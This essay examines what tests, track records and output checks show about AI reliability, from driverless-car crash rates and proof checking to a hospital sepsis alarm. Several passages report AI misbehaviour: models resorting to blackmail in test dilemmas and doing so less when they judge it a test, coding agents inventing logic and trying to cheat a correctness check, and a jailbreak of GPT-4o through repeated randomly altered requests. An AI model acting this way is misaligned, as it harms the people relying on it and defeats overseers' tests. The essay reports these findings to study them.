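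The researchers then tried training on conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice. These look much less like the test, because the model doesn't have to act and isn't the one facing temptation. A dataset of these conversations about one twenty-eighth the size of the largest set of test-like dilemmas lowered the rate by as much, and the model also did better on the audits.

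Both methods gave about the same score on the original test, but the score is much better evidence of the claimed ability for the model trained on advice. An obvious rival explanation for the other model's score is that it learned how to behave in that sort of story. The released models fit this pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was trained with the newer methods.

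The audits are tests too, so a developer who trained on similar cases would spoil them in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations that none of their tests cover. Most of their experiments used older and smaller models, so the exact figures may not apply to current ones. Anyone reading a score should still ask what the developer trained on and look for a result on a test that played no part in the training.

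### Why exams work for people

Someone might reasonably object that people also qualify through imperfect tests. A driving examiner watches a learner for less than an hour, and a medical exam covers a tiny fraction of the cases a doctor will see. Students cram from past papers and guess what the examiner wants to hear. If society licenses drivers and doctors on this basis, it seems unfair to demand much more of an AI system.

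But an examiner can rely on a great deal of knowledge about people. Someone who can diagnose a rare disease on paper can almost certainly understand the same question in different words, and will notice if a patient stops breathing. The exam doesn't have to test these abilities because in people they go together. Bean and colleagues note that human exams rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, whereas small changes in wording are known to affect language models. The viewer who expected Chapman's dishwasher to make the beds was also relying on which abilities go together in people.

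People's limited memory also helps make their exam scores evidence of understanding. No student can memorise millions of questions, so understanding the subject is usually the easiest way to pass. A model can train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so memorising may be easier for it than understanding.

To qualify, doctors must also spend years treating patients under supervision, and researchers have compared their exam results with their later work. In 2007 Robyn Tamblyn and colleagues reported that Canadian doctors who had scored poorly on communication in their licensing exam later received more complaints. The exam is imperfect, but there is evidence that its results predict how doctors later perform.

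Ryan Burnell and colleagues compared 29 language models on 27 tasks in 2023 and found that three broad abilities explained most of the differences between the models. A model that does well on one reasoning test will therefore probably do well on another. But developers can break this correlation by training for a particular test, as happened with the blackmail dilemmas, so it may not hold for the next model.

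AI systems are also much easier to examine than people. A tester can give the same model ten thousand questions, reword each one five times and run everything in the software that the hospital will use. Every copy of that version will have the same weights as the one tested. Testing this thorough could give better evidence than any examiner has about a new doctor. But there is usually no follow-up. A hospital could start by having the system answer real patients' questions alongside a doctor, without anyone acting on its answers, and checking whether versions with higher exam scores also give better advice.

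## Calculating how much trust a record of success can carry

Suppose a hospital runs such a trial. The system answers 300 patients' questions alongside a doctor, who finds no serious mistakes in its answers. The patients are typical of those the hospital treats, and the doctor checks exactly what the hospital cares about, so construct validity isn't a problem. The hospital can calculate roughly how common serious mistakes could be, but it still can't conclude that the system never makes them.

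### The rule of three

If a system fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)^n. A system that fails 1% of the time has about a 4.9% chance of 300 successes in a row (0.99^300), and a worse system has an even smaller chance. So a clean record of 300 cases is fairly good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%.

Statisticians usually set the upper limit at the failure rate p that would give a system a 5% chance of getting through n trials without a failure. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The rule of three therefore states that if a system has no failures in n independent, representative trials, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. Showing a rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials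 without a failure. A single failure in the hospital's 300 cases would raise the limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

The 95% describes how often the method works, which is easy to confuse with the chance that this particular system is good. If twenty companies each run 300 tests on a system that fails 1% of the time, about one of them will see no failures, by luck. A hospital that hears only from that company will think it has strong evidence.

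### Jobs with a hundred steps

A clean record on single steps is much weaker evidence about long jobs, because errors compound. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 100 steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time (0.99^100). A tester who has seen 300 clean steps can't rule out that 1% error rate, and so can't rule out a mistake in nearly two-thirds of the system's 100-step jobs.

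To support the claim that the system completes 95% of such jobs, the tester needs to show a failure rate below about 0.05% per step, which takes about 5,800 steps without a failure. Alternatively, the tester can run 59 complete jobs without a failure, since 0.95^59 is just under 5%. Running complete jobs takes nearly the same amount of work but is the better test, because the result doesn't depend on whether errors within a job are independent, and mistakes that the system notices and corrects don't count against it.

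### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers were arguing about the limits of testing long before deep learning became popular. A common requirement for the most critical systems in airliners was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) points out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

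In the same year, Butler and Finelli of NASA's Langley centre calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. If a flight computer has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, testers running a single copy would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see it fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years. By the rule of three, they would have to run the test about three times as long without a failure to support the one-in-a-billion claim.

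If a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and a user knows nothing else about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing at only about 50%. So a clean record supports predictions about a period of similar length, but is very weak evidence about a period a thousand times longer.

Fixing faults as they are found improves a program more and more slowly, because the common faults show up early and the ones that remain are rare and hard to find. Butler and Finelli examined a program whose failure rate had fallen from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1% as programmers removed six bugs. They extended the trend and found that the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the airliner requirement, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about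 a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the answer that at least two of them give. If each version fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Butler and Finelli conclude that engineers would have to measure how often versions fail together, which takes as long as testing the whole system.

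One exception is a program that receives one input a day and that testers can run in a tenth of a second. By Butler and Finelli's calculation, it needs only about 1.3 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, also acknowledge that much faster computers have made very long simulated tests possible, though people then have to worry about whether the simulator is accurate and whether the program that marks the answers is right. They say they never set a fixed limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect.

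These arguments apply to any complex software, including programs that people wrote line by line and understood well, so deep learning didn't create the problem. But engineers can sometimes prove things about a conventional program by analysing its code, and they are much less likely to manage that with billions of trained weights. The arguments also matter mainly for rare disasters. A hospital that would accept one serious mistake in 1,000 answers can collect the 3,000 cases needed to check that rate.

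### 275 million miles

Driving is a harder case because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to calculate how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were at least as safe. The rule of three gives 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

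That distance would show only that the cars were probably no worse than human drivers. To estimate the cars' death rate to within 20%, researchers would need to see about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles of driving if the cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone could not establish the cars' safety before the public used them.

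Companies put them on the road anyway, in a few cities at first, and one of them has now covered almost the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It doesn't have the clean record that the calculation assumes, because in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. Waymo considers its mileage still too small for a useful comparison of fatal crashes alone. But less severe crashes are much more common, so researchers can compare those with far fewer miles:

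| Crashes involving | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | 95% interval for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85–99% |
| An airbag going off | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79–85% |

The intervals are calculated from Waymo's crash counts using the usual formula for rare events, treating the human rates as exact. The interval for serious injuries is the widest because Waymo had only about three such crashes. But human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance, so luck is very unlikely to explain the difference.

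### Whether the comparison is fair

The human crash figures are a bigger source of doubt than luck. Driverless-car companies have had to report even small scrapes to the US government, while people often don't report crashes at all. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to account for them. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also leaves out freeways and gives more weight to human crashes in the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

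Waymo has an interest in the result, so an outside check is valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund, published one in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of hundreds of incidents involving driverless cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted 64 crashes that met this test in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas, or 68% fewer (95% interval: 60% to 75%). The judgements were subjective, and the mileage figures came from Waymo, but the method is quite different from Waymo's own and also gives a large reduction.

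Insurance claims provide similar evidence. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers.

Injuries fell partly because nearly half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty, so there were fewer people to hurt. Waymo answers that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag fell by about as much as crashes that injured someone.

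The IIHS study also shows how little a small sample can prove. In Austin, Waymo's crash rate was 3% higher than the human rate, but this was based on two crashes. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was slightly higher than the human rate, but there were only three such crashes, and the interval ran from 62% lower to almost four times as high. Waymo had no fatal crashes in that period. At the human rate it would have had about 1.1, so cars as dangerous as human drivers would have had roughly a one-in-three chance of having none.

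The evidence on ordinary crashes is much stronger, and collecting it didn't require a complete account of the software. Waymo's cars depend heavily on trained networks, and people now have good reason to trust them on the streets where they have driven. The record covers the whole service, including the remote staff who advise the cars in uncertain situations, and compares it with average human driving, including drunk and distracted driving. Teoh and colleagues note that a crash rate lower than that average doesn't by itself make a car "safe". In IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, calls the cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale".

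### How a good record can mislead

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and representative, and that neither the system nor its conditions will change afterwards. If any of these assumptions is wrong, the calculated limit can be far too low.

Trials are often less independent than they look. Suppose the hospital's 300 questions were 30 questions, each in ten wordings. If the system tends to get all ten versions right or all ten wrong, the hospital has effectively run 30 trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate is about 10%, not 1%. Failures in use can also happen together, because every copy of a system has the same weaknesses. When a power cut knocked out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped in the streets at the same time, whereas one human driver confused by a dark traffic light would block only one junction.

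Under distribution shift, the old cases no longer represent the new ones. None of the five cities in Waymo's figures gets much snow, so 271 million miles there are very weak evidence of how its cars would drive in a blizzard. Waymo suspended its service in Atlanta after its cars could not handle floods, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

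Shifts would matter less if a system could detect unfamiliar cases and flag them for help. *Calibrated and uncertain?* (Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser, 2025) tested six methods that estimate their own uncertainty, four of them based on deep learning. On cases like those in training, all six were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the answers they gave with 80% confidence were right. But none of the deep-learning methods consistently became less certain on cases far from the training data. The study shows that a system can be well calibrated on a test and still be confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases, though it used only three small artificial datasets and so doesn't show that every such method fails.

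Updates cause a different problem, since a record applies only to the version that produced it. Littlewood and Strigini warn that fixing one fault may introduce another, and that there is no limit to how much worse a critical program could become as a result. On a strict view, testers should start counting again from zero after every change. Waymo instead pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because dividing them would leave too few to judge each one. It relies on separate checks before releasing a new version.

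Pooling results across software versions is reasonable if the question is how well Waymo develops its software. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites an earlier comparison, after 7.1 million miles, in which Waymo had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The figure is now 82%, after many updates and a large expansion, so the updates have apparently not made the cars less safe. This gives some reason to trust the next version, but less than that version's own record would.

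Attackers look for the cases that a system gets wrong, so its average failure rate is a poor guide to how it will do against them. If a chatbot gives in to one attempt in 1,000, an attacker who makes 3,000 independent attempts has about a 95% chance of success, which is the rule of three in reverse. In 2024 John Hughes and colleagues tested GPT-4o this way by repeating harmful requests with random changes, such as scrambled letters and odd capitals. With up to 10,000 tries each, they got past its refusals on 89% of the requests. An attacker who finds a weakness once can also share it with others.

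Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic measured this in 2025 with a blackmail dilemma like those Kutasov and colleagues used. They asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether the situation was real. It resorted to blackmail 55.1% of the time when it wrote that the situation seemed real, and 6.5% of the time when it wrote that it was probably in a test.

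The difference doesn't prove that recognising the test made the model behave better. The model may not have believed what it wrote, and the two groups of answers may have differed in other ways. But if recognition caused even part of the difference, running more tests of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would just measure more precisely how the model behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. The hospital can avoid much of this problem by running the system on real patients' questions, in the ordinary software, without marking them as a test.

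### Trust without an explanation

The hospital's trial and Waymo's mileage both support trust in a system without explaining how it works. Some philosophers think such evidence can be enough. According to reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman set out in 1979, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that mostly produces true beliefs. Someone with good eyesight who sees a tree is justified in believing it is there, even if they know nothing about optics.

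In *Grounds for trust*, Durán and Formanek (2018) apply this idea to computer simulations. A simulation may involve so many steps that no person could check them all, which philosophers call epistemic opacity. Durán and Formanek argue that people can still be justified in trusting the results if the simulation is a reliable process, a view they call computational reliabilism. They offer four kinds of evidence for reliability, so on their view, trust requires much more than a good record.

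Engineers who simulate a bridge in high winds can check that the program solves its equations correctly (verification) and that its results match measurements on real bridges (validation). Durán and Formanek count these two checks together as one kind of evidence. The engineers can also change some assumptions and see whether the result stays about the same (robustness analysis). They can look at how earlier simulations of this type turned out, including the unsuccessful ones, and draw on expert knowledge of bridges and simulation.

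*Beyond transparency* (2025) extends computational reliabilism to algorithms in general. Some of reliabilism's sources of evidence apply easily to AI. Waymo's mileage, for example, is a history of implementations, and the ink test on the skin-cancer network is a kind of robustness analysis. Verification is harder to apply. The bridge program is supposed to solve equations that engineers already trust, but nobody has an equation for what a pedestrian looks like. Developers can check that the network's arithmetic is right, but that doesn't show whether its weights are any good. The evidence for an AI system therefore has to come mostly from the other sources.

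In "Understanding from Machine Learning Models", the philosopher Emily Sullivan takes up the slightly different question of when a model can help people understand its subject. She argues that the main obstacle is usually a lack of evidence linking the model to its subject, which she calls link uncertainty, and that the model's complexity matters much less. One of her examples is a network that detects skin cancer in photographs. Doctors already have a great deal of evidence that a mole's appearance is related to whether it is cancerous, so they have good reason to think the network could be using something real. There is far less evidence linking face shape to sexual orientation, so people learn very little about faces from the network that sorted dating photographs, however accurate it was.

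Sullivan is writing about understanding, and a prediction can be reliable even if nobody learns anything from it. But evidence of a link also helps people judge where a prediction is likely to hold. If cancer itself causes a mole to look a certain way, the link should hold in another hospital, but it may not if the network relies on ink. This evidence only helps if the network uses the link, and the ink experiment shows that good evidence about moles doesn't guarantee that it does.

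The main objection to relying on reliability alone is that a record covers cases of some kind, and somebody has to decide which kind the next case belongs to. Philosophers call this the generality problem. A Waymo ride through a flooded street in Atlanta is a Waymo ride, a ride in Atlanta and a ride through deep water. The cars have an excellent record overall, a good one in Atlanta and perhaps almost none in deep water. People can't tell from the numbers which record to use. To choose, they need some idea of what makes the cars succeed, and critics conclude that nobody can extend a record of reliability to new cases without one.

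A reliabilist can answer that people can also test whether the record extends to new places. Waymo's rate of injury crashes is between 65% and 90% below the human rate in all five cities it reports on. But for predicting whether a new city will go well, these are five trials, not 271 million. By the same calculation that gives the rule of three, five successes in five trials show only that fewer than about 45% of new cities would go badly. Waymo also chose the cities, so they aren't a random sample.

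Most people would be more confident than that about a sixth American city, and they would be right. They know that the roads, signs and traffic laws will be similar, and that the cars respond to those things. Like Durand's knowledge of propellers, this is much less than a full account of the mechanism. It also shows where to be careful. Waymo plans to operate in London, where traffic keeps to the left, and its engineers can test for that difference because they know about it. They can't test for a difference that affects the network but that nobody has thought of.

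## Checking the output when the system cannot be checked

A hospital needs to know a system's track record because it must rely on each answer before it knows whether the answer is right. But people can check some answers directly, and then it hardly matters how the system produced them or how often it fails. If a chatbot gives 83 and 97 as the factors of 8,051, anyone can multiply them. Chapman's inference from "extremely error-prone" to "unsafe" fails for a task like this, as long as somebody checks the answer with a reliable method.

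### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), a conjecture about a puzzle called 3-SAT. The puzzle consists of true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each involving three of the variables, such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true". The question is whether any choice of values meets every condition. With 100 variables there are about 10^30 choices. Checking one choice is quick, but finding one that works can take a very long time. According to the problem page *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*, the fastest method known in August 2026 took about 1.307^n steps for n variables, so adding ten variables multiplied the number of steps by about 15.

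The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains the hypothesis in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed in 1999 that there is a constant c above zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. The August record corresponds to a c of about 0.39. If the hypothesis were true, researchers might have lowered that figure, but they could not have brought it arbitrarily close to zero.

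The evidence for conjectures of this kind was partly a track record. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Gasarch lists his reasons for believing three similar conjectures. His first reason for each is that many people had looked for a fast algorithm and failed, which he says is not mathematical evidence.

Leaving out a constant, the exponent in OpenAI's algorithm is n multiplied by (log log n)/√(log n). That fraction approaches zero as n grows, so no value of c works, but it shrinks very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, it is 1 for n = 65,536 variables and still 1/2 for n = 2^256, a number with 78 digits.

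*A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, after writing 14 million tokens (pieces of text). Researchers then worked with Claude on the presentation. The paper's listing is labelled "Human understanding: some parts", so people had good reason to accept the proof before anyone fully understood it.

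### What a proof checker does

The reason was that both companies had translated their results into Lean, a language for writing mathematics so precisely that a computer can check it. A person or an AI system writes down the definitions, the theorem and the proof. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts the proof only if every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps. If earlier lines establish that n is even and that the square of any even number is even, the kernel will accept "n² is even" but not "n² is a multiple of 8", which doesn't follow from those lines.

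Proofs written for people leave a lot out. In *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow describes an argument that needs a quantity such as n²/2ⁿ to be less than 1. This is false for inputs of two, three or four symbols, so a Lean version has to handle short inputs separately. Another step, which he calls "painfully obviously true", is very complicated to write out formally. This extra work used to make formal proofs rare, but AI systems can now do much of it.

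Human referees are a less dependable check. Fortnow noted in *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) that few qualified people in mathematics are willing to carefully check long, specialised proofs. Another complexity theorist, Scott Aaronson, complains on his blog that a journal published a "nonsense paper" titled "SAT requires exhaustive search", and that several specialists had to ask the editors to retract it.

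### What people still have to trust

A proof in Lean leaves much less to trust, though it doesn't remove the need for trust entirely. The kernel could contain a bug, as the kernels of proof checkers occasionally have. But it is far smaller than the model that wrote the proof, every proof in Lean depends on it, and people can check the same proof with a separately written program. They can also have Lean list the axioms a proof uses, which exposes any gap the author filled with an assumption.

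The formal statement is more likely to cause trouble, because the kernel can't check whether it means what people think it means. A theorem about running time, for example, needs a definition of a "step". If that definition counted any multiplication as one step, however long the numbers, a program could do a huge amount of work in a few steps. The proof might then be valid but irrelevant to real computers.

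People therefore have to read the statement, though it is much shorter than the proof. Szeider read it within a day of the announcement and reported in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the Lean version correctly states the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that is still enough to refute the hypothesis.

He also calculated that even the best version of OpenAI's algorithm simply tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses. That number has more than 39,000 digits, so the algorithm is no better than trying every possibility on any puzzle that a computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) that it will never beat the methods people already use. The theorem is true and important, but a company that bought scheduling software because "AI has cracked 3-SAT" would be making a mistake. A proof checker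 could not catch that mistake, because it checks whether the proof is valid, not whether the algorithm is useful.

By 28 October, two days after OpenAI's announcement, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler proof, aiming for clarity rather than the best bound. Fortnow had not checked the original proof, but he thought it safe to assume that the hypothesis was "toast". Gasarch notes in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (2026) that in November both companies' systems also proved VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of the still unproved P ≠ NP.

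The simpler proofs matter because someone can check a proof without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours as a student checking a manuscript by Johan Håstad until he felt he had verified every step. His supervisor then asked for the intuition behind it, and he had none. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* accordingly describes the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data". Checking a proof is enough for someone who only needs to know whether the theorem is true, but a mathematician who wants to build on it also needs to understand why the proof works.

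### A game rebuilt byte by byte

Software offers another kind of answer key. Programmers write a game as readable source code, and a program called a compiler turns it into the bytes that a computer runs. Companies usually sell only the bytes. Working back from the bytes to source code is called decompilation. *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a description of it as historically "a brutally difficult, time consuming task".

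Matching decompilation aims to produce source code that the original compiler turns into exactly the same bytes as the finished game. A computer can compare the two quickly. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* explains that AI agents can therefore keep trying for hours without a person checking their work. The agents also had a head start on many games because volunteers had already spent five or six years on them.

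Heumann (2026), in *500+ Billion Tokens Later*, describes what can happen without such a check. He and some friends set AI agents to rebuild a shooting game from 2009. In the first month, three agents wrote code and a fourth reviewed it. The game started, showed its menu and loaded maps, so the team thought the work was going well. The code was very readable, but much of it was wrong. The agents had invented some of the logic and left other parts out. The reviewing agent often accepted the reasons the others gave in their comments instead of comparing their code with the original.

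Heumann blamed himself and his team for never defining "correctness", and they added an automatic test of whether each rebuilt function matched the original. According to Tom's Hardware's *Dev used AI agents and more than 500 billion tokens*, the agents at first tried to cheat the test. The rebuilt game now has 99% of the original functions, and 83% match byte for byte. The remaining 16% may also be right, since different bytes can do the same job, but somebody has to test them another way.

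### Proteins that mostly fail

Laboratory tests are slower and less certain than comparing bytes, but they can still make an unreliable system useful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published in November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that designs by a general-purpose model can bind to five target proteins. GPT-6.2 designed the shapes, and specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose candidates. According to the Taiwanese news report *GPT設計蛋白質 35個測出結合訊號* (羅, 2026), a partner laboratory made 322 of these proteins and detected binding in 35 (10.9%).

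If each design independently had that chance of binding, a laboratory that made 26 would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that worked. In practice the chance depends heavily on the target. One target accounted for 18 of the 35 successes, and another for only one.

Researchers can tolerate nine failures in ten because they discard the failures before anyone depends on them. The same is true in mathematics. When OpenAI released more than 700 manuscripts at once in October, Fortnow noted in *Open No More* (2026) that its AI had solved under 10% of the problems it was given. Mathematicians still called the day historic, although a doctor with that success rate would be dangerous.

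But a low success rate requires a better check. Suppose 100 of 1,000 designs work, and a test passes all of those but also passes 5% of the 900 that don't. Then 145 designs pass, and 45 of them, nearly a third, don't work. If only ten of the 1,000 work, about 50 faulty designs also pass, so about five out of six designs that pass don't work. Lean almost never passes a bad proof, so this hardly matters for mathematics, but biologists have to repeat their measurements or confirm them with a different method.

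Sometimes testers can't get a clear measurement. The testing company Adaptyv Bio found that 354 of 1,320 proteins designed by Claude bound their targets, but it excluded one target because of poor readings, probably caused by that target's molecules sticking to one another.

### Where checking breaks down

The protein tests measured binding, which does not show that a treatment works in patients. 羅 points out that researchers must still establish whether the proteins bind only to the intended target, remain stable, have the desired biological effect and are safe. The heart drugs in CAST passed a similar test by suppressing extra beats. Checking that a reproduced game matches the original has a milder version of this problem, because a perfect copy includes every bug. Heumann's team had hoped to fix security holes too, but put that off to concentrate on reproducing the game.

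A check can also have loopholes, and a system that makes thousands of attempts is likely to find them. For example, an agent could paste the game's original machine code into the new source file. The bytes would match, but the code would be no more readable than before. People can reduce this risk by keeping some tests hidden from the system and reading a sample of what passes, though neither will catch everything.

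In some tasks, people can check one answer but not the opposite one. If a program reports that a 3-SAT puzzle has a solution, it can supply the values, and anyone can check them. If it reports that there is no solution, nobody knows how to give a short proof for every such puzzle. An AI system that reviews software has the same limitation. A programmer can often confirm a reported bug in minutes, but confirming that there are no bugs may take longer than reviewing the whole program without help.

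When a system gives advice or takes actions, evidence of a mistake may come too late to prevent harm. If a chatbot wrongly tells a patient to stay at home, the patient may not discover the mistake until the illness is much worse. If an agent sends a payment to the wrong account, the damage is already done by the time someone looks at the records. The operator can make the agent wait for approval, but this helps only if the person approving the payment knows enough to spot a wrong one.

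### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule can help people decide which outputs to check. Let p be the chance of a serious error, L the loss if nobody catches it, d the share of errors that a check would catch, and C the cost of the check. Checking is worthwhile when C is less than p × d × L.

Here are three hospital tasks with invented figures, assuming that a check catches 90% of errors:

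| Task | Chance of error | Loss per missed error | Average loss without a check | Cost of a check | Check plus remaining loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment letter | 2% | $10 | $0.20 | $1 | $1.02 |
| Drug dose | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100 | $5 | $15 |
| Summary of a long medical record | 0.5% | $20,000 | $100 | $60 | $70 |

The letters have the highest error rate, but checking every one would cost more than the mistakes do. The hospital should therefore check only a sample of letters now and then, while a pharmacist should check every dose.

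The summaries are as risky as the doses and also need checking, but a doctor has to read the whole record to find out what a summary has left out. Writing the summary herself might take only a little longer, so the hospital would gain almost nothing from the system if she checked every one. Skipping the check would save a lot, and with these figures it makes sense once the rate of serious errors is below one in 300. To show this, by the rule of three, the hospital would need to check about 900 summaries and find no serious errors. That would cost $54,000, but the hospital would pay it once for each version of the system instead of $60 for every summary.

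The rule is only as reliable as its estimates, and a clean record does not justify setting p to zero. L should include the harm to patients as well as the hospital's own costs, because a hospital that counts only its own losses will check too little. When the result comes too late, the hospital cannot check the output in time, however much it spends. It then has to present a safety case, an argument that the system is safe, before anyone uses it.

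## Deciding whether the evidence is enough for a given use

The checks described so far produce different sorts of evidence, and how much of each a hospital needs depends on how it plans to use the system. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 paper by Nguyen of Google DeepMind, distinguishes three kinds of rigor that can help sort this evidence. Conceptual rigor means being clear about what terms such as "intelligence" mean. Epistemic rigor means reaching scientific understanding, so that people can reproduce, predict and explain results. Operational rigor means getting systems to work reliably in practice, through testing, monitoring and careful design. Aircraft engineers use operational rigor to check that a machine behaves as a well-understood theory predicts, but in AI, Nguyen writes, it substitutes for prior understanding instead of being derived from it.

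Deployment always needs operational rigor, since people can build a well-understood machine badly. It also needs some conceptual rigor, because nobody can test a claim without deciding what would count as success. It is less clear whether deployment needs epistemic rigor. If people can test a system under the conditions in which they will use it, they may not need to understand it well. Nguyen thinks they do need to understand it when the aim is to stop a very capable system from causing a catastrophe, which "requires more than benchmark performance". Two medical systems illustrate the easier case, where people can test a system under the conditions of use.

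### A sepsis alarm that hospitals adopted untested

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that is more likely to kill when treatment starts late. In 2018 Epic Systems, which supplies many American hospitals with their patient-record software, released an alarm that scored every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?* that hundreds of hospitals were using it before anyone independent had evaluated it.

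In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published such an evaluation, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 stays in their own hospital. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, and the alarm missed 1,709 (67%) of them. It went off in 6,971 stays, and the patient didn't have sepsis in 88% of those. It also added little to what doctors had noticed themselves. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whom doctors had not promptly given antibiotics.

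Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, but the Michigan team found 0.63. The AUC is the chance that the alarm gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without it, so 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin. The AUC is easy to mistake for the share of sepsis cases the alarm identifies. Hospital Pharmacy Europe reported that the alarm identified 63% of cases, but it identified 33% at the setting the hospital used.

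One of the Michigan researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that the company had defined sepsis by billing codes. A billing code can record that a patient had sepsis at some point, but a doctor needs a warning before the sepsis is obvious. Better statistics could not have fixed this failure of conceptual rigor. The alarm also used antibiotic prescriptions as an input. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics often suspects an infection already, so the alarm could score well partly by repeating that suspicion, much as the skin-cancer network relied on the doctor's ink.

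The first version of the alarm was a penalised logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. Statisticians have understood this method for decades, so the alarm's failure can't count as evidence for Chapman's charge against neural networks. The failure is evidence that even a familiar method needs a local test, which would have taken little effort here. Michigan had roughly 240 cases of sepsis a month. By running the alarm silently for one month and comparing its alerts with those cases, the hospital could have estimated the share it caught to within about six percentage points, easily enough to tell 33% from a useful figure.

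Other hospitals got different results. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation* cites outside tests with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83. The alarm tended to be least accurate where doctors had most use for it. It did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

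Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, and each hospital can tune it to its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 patient visits in four American health systems. Its AUC was between 0.82 and 0.92, and it outperformed the old version at every site. The new version is harder to interpret than a weighted sum, so the less transparent model did better here, though the local tuning and a better definition of sepsis may explain much of the gain.

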